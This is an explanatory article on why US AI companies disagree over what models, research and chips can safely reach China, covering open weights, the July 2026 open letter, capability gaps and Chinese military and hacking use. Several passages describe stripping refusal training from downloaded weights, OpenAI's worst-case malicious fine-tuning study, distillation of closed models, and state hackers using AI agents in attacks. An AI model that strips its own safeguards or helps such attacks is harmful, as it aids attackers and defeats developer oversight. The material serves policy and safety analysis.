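# Why US technology companies disagree over which AI models, research and technical details are safe to share with China

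## What can an AI company share with China, and how did the argument begin?

American technology companies disagree about how much of their AI work can safely reach China. Anthropic and OpenAI, the makers of Claude and ChatGPT, keep their strongest models on servers they or their partners control. Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta defend publishing models for anyone to download. Chinese developers publish most of their models, and the best Chinese models trail the frontier (the highest general capability any model has reached) by roughly half a year.

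A language model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and anyone who has them and the model's design can run the model. Training and running a model both take compute, the processing power that comes mainly from advanced chips.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, whether or not the developer also publishes the code and training data. Many people loosely call such models "open source". A law firm can download gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and use it to summarise contracts on its own server without an internet connection. OpenAI cannot see or stop this use. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, so a student who uses ChatGPT sends text to OpenAI's service and gets text back. Software companies build on closed models in the same way, through an application programming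 interface (API), so "API access" means using a model over the internet without having a copy of it.

### Six things that can reach China

Weights give the recipient the most. A company or agency that downloads them gets the model's full capability, and can retrain it and keep using it without anyone's permission. It can also remove the safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) studied a leading Chinese open-weight model in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It noted that users who host such a model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well these resist trick prompts. Developers can't recall weights once others have copied them. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), quoted by The Decoder, warned that the growing hacking skill of open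 models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

API access lets the recipient use a model while its account is open. The developer can monitor the traffic and close the account, so this is the easiest kind of sharing to reverse. But one firm's refusal does not stop others from providing access. After OpenAI and Anthropic shut out Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, Moonshot reportedly began training on the outputs of Google's and Meta's models instead (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*).

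An AI provider can cut off a user's access to a model, but the user keeps the outputs already received. A developer can train its own model on those outputs, a technique called distillation, and gain some of the original model's skill without having its weights. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges that it linked to suspected campaigns by Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026).

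Research and engineering details reveal algorithmic knowledge, meaning the methods and designs that let a developer get more capability from the same compute. This knowledge spreads through papers, published code and employees who change jobs. A company cannot take it back after sharing it, but a rival may have already found the same method, in which case the disclosure helps that rival little.

Safety findings cover how models fail, how to test them for dangerous abilities and which fixes keep working. They too can't be taken back once shared. Some, such as a precise account of how to defeat a safeguard, help both the engineers who must fix the safeguard and the people who want to break it. Whoever finds the flaw can reduce this risk by telling the affected developer first and publishing after it is fixed.

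Chips and rented compute let the recipient train and run its own models, and Chinese firms are short of both. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, according to figures in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A buyer can use a chip for years, but a provider can end a rental overnight. Since 19 November 2026 a US rule has required a licence before Chinese companies use large clusters of advanced American chips in data centres abroad. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

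### Who might receive it

"China" refers to several different recipients in these arguments, which causes much of the confusion. Commercial rivals such as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba want to build better models and sell them. They can harm an American company by taking its business and shortening its lead. Methods, outputs and compute help them most, while the weights of a model weaker than their own show them little beyond its design.

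The Chinese military and security services are a separate worry. American officials and lawmakers fear that Beijing could use powerful AI for surveillance, cyber operations and military decisions, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. These agencies can also get models from Chinese companies, so how much an American release helps them depends on how good those models are.

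Criminals are the third group, and they need not be Chinese. A ransomware gang cannot train a frontier model, but it can download one, and it benefits equally whether a Chinese or an American company published the weights. It doesn't need the best model and can use a six-month-old one that is good enough.

A measure that works against one of these recipients may do nothing against another. Closing accounts that belong to Chinese companies slows a rival's distillation but does not affect the gang, which has already downloaded its model. Withholding an American model's weights keeps the gang from downloading that model but does not stop a Chinese laboratory from collecting outputs.

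### From open publication to the clash of July 2026

Open publication was the norm in AI research for decades. Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, in a 2017 paper that anyone could read and build on. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit that promised to share its work.

OpenAI became less open in stages. In February 2019 it held back the full version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released it that November. In 2020 it offered GPT-3 only through an API. When GPT-4 appeared in March 2023, OpenAI's technical report left out the model's size, design and the make-up of its training data. The report cited both competition and safety as reasons, and outsiders have had trouble telling the two motives apart ever since.

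Meta, by contrast, gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had leaked them to the public. That July, Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download, under a licence that allowed most commercial use. Chinese models were then far behind. In May 2023 GPT-4 scored more than 1,300 points on Arena, where users vote between rival models' answers, while the best Chinese model scored fewer than 1,000, according to Stanford figures reported by Fortune (2026).

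On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, then little known outside China, released the weights of R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. R1 startled people because it was so capable for the computing power used to train it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, estimates that R1 took about a fifth of the training compute of GPT-4, yet it scored 139 on the group's index of general capability, which combines many tests into one scale, against 126 for GPT-4's first version. The comparison somewhat overstates DeepSeek's achievement, because methods had improved for nearly two years between the two models. Investors' alarm wiped $1 trillion off American technology stocks, according to Gul (2026) in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*.

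Publishing weights then became the usual practice in China. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) found that by March 2026 most Chinese laboratories did it, and developers had built over 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. OpenAI partly returned to open weights in August 2025 with gpt-oss-120b. Two days later it released GPT-5, a closed model that scored about ten points higher on Epoch's index.

The disagreement became public in the summer of 2026. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, and on 16 July Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a very large model whose weights it promised to publish within days. Meanwhile, OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying regulators in Washington with concerns about Chinese open models, according to five people close to the discussions cited in The Business Times' *Silicon Valley divided over restricting Chinese AI* (2026). On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote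 in his first post on X that "the world needs both frontier closed models and frontier open models". Satya Nadella of Microsoft praised open-source software nine minutes later. Both had signed an open letter defending open weights. OpenAI later signed it too, and Anthropic replied with its own statement.

### How far Chinese models trail American ones

Most estimates express the gap between Chinese and American models in months. An evaluator gives a Chinese model and a series of older American models the same tests, finds the American model that performs about as well as the Chinese one, and counts the months between their releases. Epoch AI used this method to estimate that Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to fourteen months.

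Measurements from the first half of 2026 fall in the same range. CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the frontier. It found GLM-5.2, from June 2026, about equal to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of six months. UK AISI found that the leading open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on hacking tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, as reported by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*. (Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which has a stake in the matter, but the figures are UK AISI's.) Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 between open-weight and closed models, regardless of nationality. This is a rough guide to the Chinese lag only because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

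The measured gap between American and Chinese models depends heavily on the test. On problems from a mathematics contest for secondary schools, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 98.6 per cent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 99.5. On a private test that asks a model to rewrite working software in another programming language, the scores were 42 and 80. Easy tests hide differences because every strong model scores near the maximum, and questions from public tests can end up in training data. Stanford's figure of a 2.7 per cent American lead on Arena in March 2026 is therefore compatible with Chinese models being many months behind on harder work. Kimi K3's results in July also varied by test. It beat the best American models in Arena's test of web-page coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But in a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on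 average, while the best American models got past step 28, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

The gap has probably grown since then. *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held all top ten places in the ranking of the testing firm Artificial Analysis on 8 December 2026. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, was twelfth with 47 points, 18 behind Claude Fable 5.2. In January the gap was 4 points. Part of that growth comes from a revision of the index, which now gives more weight to unpublished questions and to long tasks that a model must carry out by itself. But the gap also grew from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month, as the top American score rose by 7 points and the top Chinese score by 1.

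According to The News International, DeepSeek's researchers estimated in October that they were three to six months behind, and that the lag could reach nine months if they lost all access to American models for distillation. Half a year is a reasonable estimate, though the lag is longer on difficult tasks and there is some reason to expect it to grow. That estimate covers only models that outsiders have been able to test. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that Chinese laboratories may well have very good systems that they have not shown.

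### Releasing American models and using Chinese ones

Coverage of this disagreement mixes two disputes. The first is over whether American companies should publish model weights, which customers they should accept, and how much detail they should include in papers. The fear is that AI capabilities will spread abroad and strengthen rivals, armies or criminals.

The other dispute is over which Chinese models Americans should use. Using these models could cause harm even if nothing leaves the United States. The fear is that Americans will depend on a foreign supplier, and that the models will behave in ways ordinary testing does not catch. A November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) described Chinese open-weight models as already widespread in the American economy. Its foreword compares them to cheap Huawei and ZTE network equipment, which American carriers bought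 for years and which then cost billions of dollars to remove.

A person can consistently want American companies to publish their weights but Chinese models kept out of government offices, or want American frontier models closed but see no harm in a start-up running Qwen. The phrase "ban on open models" obscures these differences because it could mean forbidding American companies to publish models or forbidding American customers to download them. Anthropic, which wants tighter limits on what China can obtain, wrote in July that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

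The disputes do overlap in the market. A business that wants to run a model on its own machines has to use one that somebody has published, and the House committee found that the United States has no open-weight model that matches the Chinese ones on both price and performance.

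## Which companies take which side, and what does each stand to gain?

Most large American technology companies have publicly defended open-weight models, including several that keep their own best models closed. Anthropic is the main exception, though it has not asked for a ban on them. The companies disagree more sharply over whether governments should test powerful models before release, and over whether Nvidia should sell advanced chips to China.

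### The open letter of 24 July 2026

Jensen Huang used his first post on X to share Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its 25 signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell and Palantir, which makes data-analysis software for governments and businesses. Developers of open models such as Mistral and Reflection also signed, as did companies such as Replit that build products on other firms' models, the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, and the Linux Foundation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, pointed out that these three would gain most from a crackdown on open models.

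Google and OpenAI signed the letter over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. Willison, who credits Microsoft with steering the letter, put the number of signatories at 235 on 2 August. The total has since passed 270, and Microsoft has closed the list. The final version, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Palantir and SpaceX among its signatories, but not Anthropic.

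The signatories' case is mainly economic. A start-up or university can build on a published model instead of training its own or paying frontier prices for every task. Published models also create competition among the companies that supply chips, cloud services and applications. A customer that runs a model itself keeps control of its data and does not depend on one provider.

On security, the signatories concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still oppose a prohibition, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that more people can find and fix flaws in a model they can inspect. They add that closed models can be breached or fail in ways outsiders cannot see, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

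The signatories ask policymakers to expand access to compute for start-ups and researchers, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They do not say when a restriction would stop being premature, and they name no capability level or test result that would justify keeping a model's weights private.

The signatories also call distillation a widely used way to improve and evaluate models, and ask officials not to confuse it with misappropriation. They accept that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" are a legitimate concern and want targeted legal and commercial remedies. The distinction matters because developers often distil their own models. Meta, for example, trained its small Muse Glimmer models on the outputs of its larger Muse Spark. A rule against all distillation would cover this as well as the copying that American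 officials accuse Chinese companies of.

The word "China" does not appear in the letter, but a Chinese model prompted it. Fortune (2026) noted that the letter came a week after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, and officials in Washington were considering a ban on Chinese open models. The signatories do not distinguish between publishing American models and using Chinese ones, so a signature is weak evidence of what a company thinks is safe to share with China.

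### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic published a response by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 27 July. He denied that the company wanted a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

Amodei mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has. It could then gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people far more thoroughly than before. He considers the Chinese Communist Party the most capable threat. He thinks this danger does not depend on whether such a government publishes its models, and the worst case may be a model that a developer trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese military and security services.

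Misuse is Amodei's secondary concern. People could use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and the models may have serious alignment problems, pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Amodei thinks open-weight models may carry more of this risk because their developers lose control of them. But he argues that banning American businesses from using them would not help, since the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

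He supports three measures instead:

- The United States should stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling. Amodei sees this as the most direct way to keep China from overtaking the United States.
- The government should deter industrial-scale distillation, the organised collection of a closed model's outputs to train a rival. Amodei believes it lets Chinese developers get within a few months of the frontier with fewer chips than they would otherwise need.
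- All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should undergo mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He adds that testing would have to be global to work, so China would need to take part.

Amodei agrees with much of the letter. He accepts that open weights widen access, give customers more control and increase competition for at least some uses. He also supports targeted remedies for distillation. But he rejects the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely. In biology, for example, he fears that an attacker with a capable model could quickly make a dangerous virus, while defenders would need years to respond.

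Even without a ban, mandatory testing could keep some open models from being published. Testers can count a closed model's filters and account monitoring as protection, but with an open model they have to consider what happens after someone removes the safeguards. A closed model could therefore pass while an equally capable open one fails. Amodei says that testing should establish whether open models are riskier, but he does not say what should happen to a model that fails. He welcomes proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. The rule would then apply mainly to large developers, including Meta and any Chinese company near the frontier that wanted to release its models in the United States.

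### Where the other companies stand

Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that OpenAI, like Anthropic, has warned officials about the risks of powerful open-weight models. But OpenAI has also defended such models in public. A spokesperson told Axios that Chinese advances were "not an argument against openness" and that the company saw open source as part of "democratizing access", but within a national framework. The company did not explain how the framework would work.

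On 23 July, the day before the letter appeared, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Fortune journalists that "having more models is a good thing" but did not directly oppose a ban on Chinese ones, according to Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*. OpenAI signed the letter within days. Dean Ball, the company's head of strategic futures, sounded less relaxed than Brockman. He acknowledged in a post that Kimi K3 seemed very good but also warned of a world dominated by open weights, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

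Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was excited for the world to build on "an open AI stack created in the United States", according to Fortune's *OpenAI’s open-source pivot shows how U.S. tech is trying to catch up* (2025). So far, the company has published a model that can compete with free Chinese ones while charging for a better one.

Altman is less committed to chip controls than Amodei. In 2025 he told CNBC his instinct was that export controls alone would not work, and suggested that people might build their own chip factories or find other workarounds (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says that export controls alone won’t hold back*). He has also told lawmakers that the government should fund safety testing but not make models wait for approval (The Next Web, *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch*). Amodei, by contrast,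 wants testing before release to be compulsory.

Google keeps its strongest Gemini models closed but regularly releases smaller open ones, as TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* noted. It has said less about this dispute than OpenAI or Anthropic, and its signature on the letter is the clearest evidence of its position.

Meta has changed course more than any of the others. In 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future", but by July 2025 he was saying that Meta would have to be careful about which models it published (Fortune, 2025). In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model, at first only for its own products and a few partners. Fortune (2026) described this as more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals, though Meta said it hoped to open later versions. Meta began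 charging for access in July, according to Oman Observer's *Meta unveils an open version of its most powerful AI model* (2026). It signed the open letter the same month.

On 10 August Meta released Muse Glimmer, a family of open-weight models small enough to run on a laptop, and promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark too. In an essay that day, Zuckerberg opposed restrictions on foreign open models and called instead for removing hurdles that hold American ones back (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). He does not favour sharing everything with China, however, and in the same essay he praised chip controls, which he said "have been successful for slowing the progress of foreign labs" (The Star, 2026, *Five takeaways from Zuckerberg’s 6,500-word manifesto on AI*).

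Meta kept its promise on 15 October, when *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced a model with 816 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. The model can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers. Meta gave it extra safety training because of the particular risks of open weights, and judged that it met the company's own release thresholds. The licence lets many developers use the model for free but limits commercial use. This is the largest change in any company's position since August, as Meta had been selling Muse Spark as a closed model only three months earlier.

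Besides signing, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July, whose members want regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". Huang opposes the chip controls that Amodei wants to tighten. He has argued that cutting China off pushes its companies towards domestic suppliers such as Huawei, and that it would be "a grave mistake" to let non-American chips become the global standard, as Windows Central reported.

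Microsoft hosts the letter and leads the campaign behind it. Microsoft, Amazon and Google also offer the weights of Muse Spark Open through their cloud services, where customers can rent the machines to run it. Amazon, Palantir and SpaceX have signed the letter. SpaceX took over Elon Musk's AI company xAI in early 2026, and its AI division, SpaceXAI, is also a founding member of Nvidia's alliance, although it sells access to closed versions of its Grok models.

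The letter contains nothing about chip sales, so a signature alone does not indicate a position on them.

| Company | Position on open weights | Position on chip sales to China | Main source of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opposes a ban; wants mandatory testing of all highly capable models | Against | Access to closed models |
| OpenAI | Signed; wants a national framework; publishes some models but keeps the strongest closed | Doubted in 2025 that controls alone would work | Subscriptions and access to closed models |
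| Google | Signed; publishes smaller models but keeps the strongest closed | None in the letter | Advertising |
| Meta | Signed; opposes limits on foreign open models; published Muse Spark Open in October | Supports current controls | Advertising |
| Microsoft | Led the letter | None in the letter | Cloud services and software |
| Nvidia | Signed; founded an alliance for open models | In favour | Chips for data centres |
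| Amazon | Signed | None in the letter | Online retail; cloud services bring in much of the profit |
| Palantir | Signed | None in the letter | Software for governments and businesses |
| SpaceX | Signed; its AI division joined Nvidia's alliance | None in the letter | Satellite internet and rocket launches |

### Do the positions follow business interest?

Critics, including White House AI adviser David Sacks, accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of seeking regulatory capture, in which rules meant to protect the public instead protect established companies from competition. After Anthropic declined to sign the letter, Sacks and others accused it of using safety concerns to defend its business model, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. The criticism continued in November, when Stokel-Walker (2026) wrote in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest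 problem* that big American laboratories were warning of risk just as cheaper Chinese models reduced their commercial advantage.

Anthropic and OpenAI do have a lot to lose. A hosting company can download an open model and sell access to it without having paid for its training. Competition between such hosts pushes the price down towards the cost of running the model. Anthropic and OpenAI must charge more than that to recover what they spend on training. Replit buys access to models and would benefit from lower prices. Its president, Michele Catasta, told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure". The two developers were also preparing to sell shares to the public that summer, which gave them another reason to worry about their margins. (Anthropic did so in November.)

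The supporters of open models have commercial interests too. Every organisation that runs its own copy of a model needs chips, and Nvidia sells most of them. Forlini adds that OpenAI and Anthropic, both large Nvidia customers, are trying to depend on it less, so users of open models could become more important to Nvidia. Cloud companies can charge for computing power whichever model a customer chooses. Microsoft and Amazon are better protected than Nvidia against a shift towards either open or closed models, because they also sell access to closed models, and Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI and Amazon in Anthropic.

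Nvidia's interest is clearest in the argument over chip sales. Huang said in October 2025 that American policy had cut the company's share of the Chinese market from 95 per cent to zero, according to Brussels Report. Anthropic does not sell chips, so it would lose no revenue from a ban on selling them to China, and it might even gain because the ban would slow some of its competitors. Meta, which buys chips in enormous numbers, is in the same position, so Zuckerberg can support the controls at little cost to his company.

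Business interest does not predict very well which companies signed the letter. OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX all signed, even though they sell closed models. Even the early signatures did not divide cleanly by business interest. *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (James, 2026) reported that none of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, but that is true only if Muse Spark, which Meta was already selling, did not count as a frontier model.

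But signing did not oblige a company to publish anything, and Anthropic drew public criticism for refusing. What companies publish matches their business interests more closely than whether they signed. OpenAI and Google earn money from their strongest models and keep them closed. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so it can more easily afford to give a model away.

OpenAI's signature shows how hard it is to test a charge of self-interest. OpenAI sells closed models, so it would gain from restrictions on free ones, but it would lose if officials began deciding which models any company may sell. It had to work closely with the government before it released GPT-5.6 Sol in late June, and the government had effectively forced two Anthropic models off the market a few weeks earlier. Forlini suggests that this kind of intervention worried OpenAI. That explanation is plausible, but critics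 could have found a financial motive just as easily if OpenAI had refused to sign, so their accusation is not evidence of its motive.

### Evidence of conviction

A company's motive matters most when others cannot check its claims. Anthropic's count of suspected distillation attempts comes from its own records, so outsiders have to rely partly on its honesty. Motive matters much less for claims about a published model's hacking ability, because a government institute can download the model and test it.

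Holding a position before it becomes profitable is a useful sign of conviction. Amodei argued for strict chip controls in a January 2025 essay, as The Next Web noted, a year and a half before Kimi K3, so he did not invent the argument in response to that model. But Anthropic already sold closed models and DeepSeek had just alarmed investors, so the essay doesn't show that his argument was independent of his business interests. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 in February 2019 is better evidence, because the company did not yet sell access to its models. Amodei was then a senior researcher there and co-wrote the GPT-2 paper. At least at the company where he worked, concern about releasing weights came before revenue from selling access, though that concern was about misuse rather than China.

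Some of the letter's signatories do better on the same test. Mozilla and the Linux Foundation were promoting open software long before anyone sold language models, and neither sells AI chips, so their support is better evidence of conviction than Nvidia's. Meta published Llama models for years, but its support is weaker evidence than theirs because its policy changed with its commercial plans. Nolan suggests its return to open weights may be an attempt to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

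A company's support for rules that would restrict it or cost it money is also evidence about its motives. In July, Anthropic asked for mandatory testing, weeks after the government had taken two of its models off the market. It had also endorsed a version of a Massachusetts bill that would require independent testing every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies that did not comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions, according to Axios. A company that only wanted to hold back competitors would have reason to prefer lighter rules for itself. But a large developer can absorb the cost of regular testing more easily than a small one, which limits this evidence.

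Amodei's opposition to a ban on Chinese models also runs against Anthropic's immediate interest, as he pointed out. Anthropic gave up little in this case, because most of the industry already opposed a ban. Amodei's proposals on chips and distillation would slow the companies that publish the strongest free models, so Anthropic could gain much of the commercial benefit of a ban without asking for one.

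Zuckerberg took a comparable risk when he opposed a ban on Chinese models, which would remove the strongest competitors of Meta's own open models from the American market. He may have feared that restrictions on foreign models would later spread to American ones. The Next Web (2026) also observed that his vision of personal, widely available AI suits Meta's strategy. OpenAI has used the Chinese threat to help itself directly. Fortune (2025) reported that in March 2025 OpenAI asked the Trump administration to shield it from state AI laws and suggested that China would take the lead if the request was refused. Nvidia has not had to make a comparable sacrifice to support open models or to argue for chip sales.

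Advance commitments would be more convincing than past statements. Anthropic could specify which test results would show that an open model is safe to publish, and support the release of a competitor's model that achieved them. It has at least worked with the company AE Studio on training methods that might make open-weight models safer. Nvidia could name a capability that would lead it to oppose a model's publication, even though it would sell fewer chips. Meta will be tested if it builds the best model in the world and has to decide whether to give it away.

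## What could the Chinese state or other attackers do with released weights?

Chinese military researchers and hackers have already used models that anyone can download. How much a new American release would help them depends on whether it is better than the models already available, the best of which are Chinese.

### What a developer gives up

The developer of a closed model can monitor requests, close accounts and fix a weakness in its safeguards for every user at once. These measures are imperfect, and they depend on every request passing through servers that the developer or a partner controls. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that the developer permanently loses these options once the weights are public.

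Anyone with a published model's weights can train it further, and UK AISI says that this often easily undoes the training that taught the model to refuse harmful requests. A high refusal rate on the published version is therefore weak evidence of safety.

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, so it needs far more hardware than a petty criminal owns. The criminal would have to rent machines or buy access from a hosting company, which could monitor him. A state agency does not have this problem. Running costs are low. UK AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about $85 with Anthropic's closed models of similar ability.

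Attackers also misuse closed models. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude in attacks on about 30 organisations. But Anthropic noticed the activity, closed the accounts and warned the victims, none of which it could have done if the group had been running a downloaded model.

### OpenAI's test of a deliberately misused model

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers retrained the model to make it as dangerous as they could. Their paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), assumes an attacker who has technical experts and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time but could not build such a model from scratch.

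The researchers first trained the model to comply with harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 practice hacking challenges. They compared these versions with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

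The biology training worked, partly because the model no longer refused to answer. The retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's tests and lower on the others. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In further tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser.

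The hacking training achieved very little. Every model, including o3, failed all the simulated network attacks without hints. The retrained model used its time poorly, had trouble using its tools and abandoned promising approaches too soon.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety advisers concluded that the model had not reached the High level in either field. Another open-weight model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests. Both findings supported the decision to publish.

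OpenAI was evaluating its own product, though SecureBio's involvement adds some credibility. The researchers used small training sets and simple tools, so a better-prepared attacker might have got better results from the model. Because they did not retrain the Chinese models, the comparison probably understates how dangerous those models could become.

The hacking result is now badly out of date as a guide to open models. It was mostly limited by gpt-oss's weakness at long tasks in general, and newer models are much better at them. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued.

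### How much a release adds

The marginal risk of releasing a model is the harm people could do with it that they couldn't already do with other models and tools. This risk can be small even for a dangerous model if an equally dangerous one is already public.

A ransomware gang that can download gpt-oss-120b in the summer of 2026 can also download GLM-5.2, which CAISI judged to be probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out that June. The American model therefore adds almost nothing to the abilities of the gang, or to those of a Chinese intelligence agency. It still adds a little risk, because a weaker model may be cheaper to run or better at a particular task. In OpenAI's tests, for example, gpt-oss beat three Chinese models at troubleshooting laboratory procedures.

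Publishing the weights of the strongest American hacking model in July 2026 would have given criminals an ability that no tested open model had. Chinese developers could also have studied the model and built on it. UK AISI and CAISI gave models 41 known flaws in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser and asked them to build working attacks. The best American models reached the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never reached it. The testers had switched off the outer safeguards on the American models, so the scores are a fair guide to what someone with the weights could have done.

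That advantage might not have lasted long. In December, UK AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a newer open-weight model, matched Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos 5 at attacking simulated company networks, according to Martin (2026), *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*. This was a different test from the one with browser flaws, so Kimi may still be behind at building attacks that exploit them. But the result suggests that withholding an American model in July would have delayed attackers by months rather than years. Those months still matter if defenders use them to find and fix flaws.

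Marginal risk can also mislead when developers apply it to one release after another. Each could publish a model only slightly better than the last and correctly say that it added little risk, while open models as a whole became very dangerous. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend considering a model's absolute risk as well. Marginal risk is also harder to calculate for China's government, because outsiders don't know what unpublished models it can use.

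### Military and surveillance use

The best-known case involves Meta's Llama. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had used an early version to build ChatBIT, a tool meant to answer military questions, process intelligence and support decisions. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company had no way to enforce it against people who already had the weights. Meta replied that one outdated model hardly mattered when China was investing so much in its own AI. The researchers described ChatBIT in an academic paper, which is not evidence that any military unit used it.

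In another case, OpenAI said in February 2025 that it had banned accounts that were using ChatGPT to help write code for a tool to monitor Western social media. The users claimed that the tool sent reports on protests to Chinese authorities, and it appeared to run at least partly on Meta's Llama. Meta could not cut off access to Llama in the same way, because the model's weights had been released.

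Later evidence points mostly to Chinese models. Reuters examined Chinese military procurement notices, patents and research papers in October 2025 and found a dozen tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. The state-owned arms maker Norinco had also presented a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek for autonomous driving in combat support. Tenders and product launches are better evidence of what the army wants and what companies promise than of what works in the field.

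American open weights therefore helped Chinese military researchers when Chinese alternatives were poor, but they are much less useful now. The Chinese military has obvious reasons to prefer a domestic model, which it can inspect and adapt with the developer's help. American weights would become more useful again if an American company released a model far better than anything China had.

### Cyberattack

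Hackers linked to the Chinese state also use Chinese models. Deccan Chronicle's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that such groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using AI for routine work and to write advanced malware. The groups may have grown or changed their targets in the same period, so AI may not explain the whole increase. Poireault's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (2026) reports that a Chinese-speaking attacker has also used DeepSeek's models to attack Asian organisations.

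The most ambitious known case is an attack on Taiwan's government that the Israeli security company Dream described in August 2026. AI agents, models that take a series of actions by themselves, carried out most of the attack. The attackers reached the island's nuclear safety agency, seven energy companies and a government email system, according to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the attack but did not blame a particular state.

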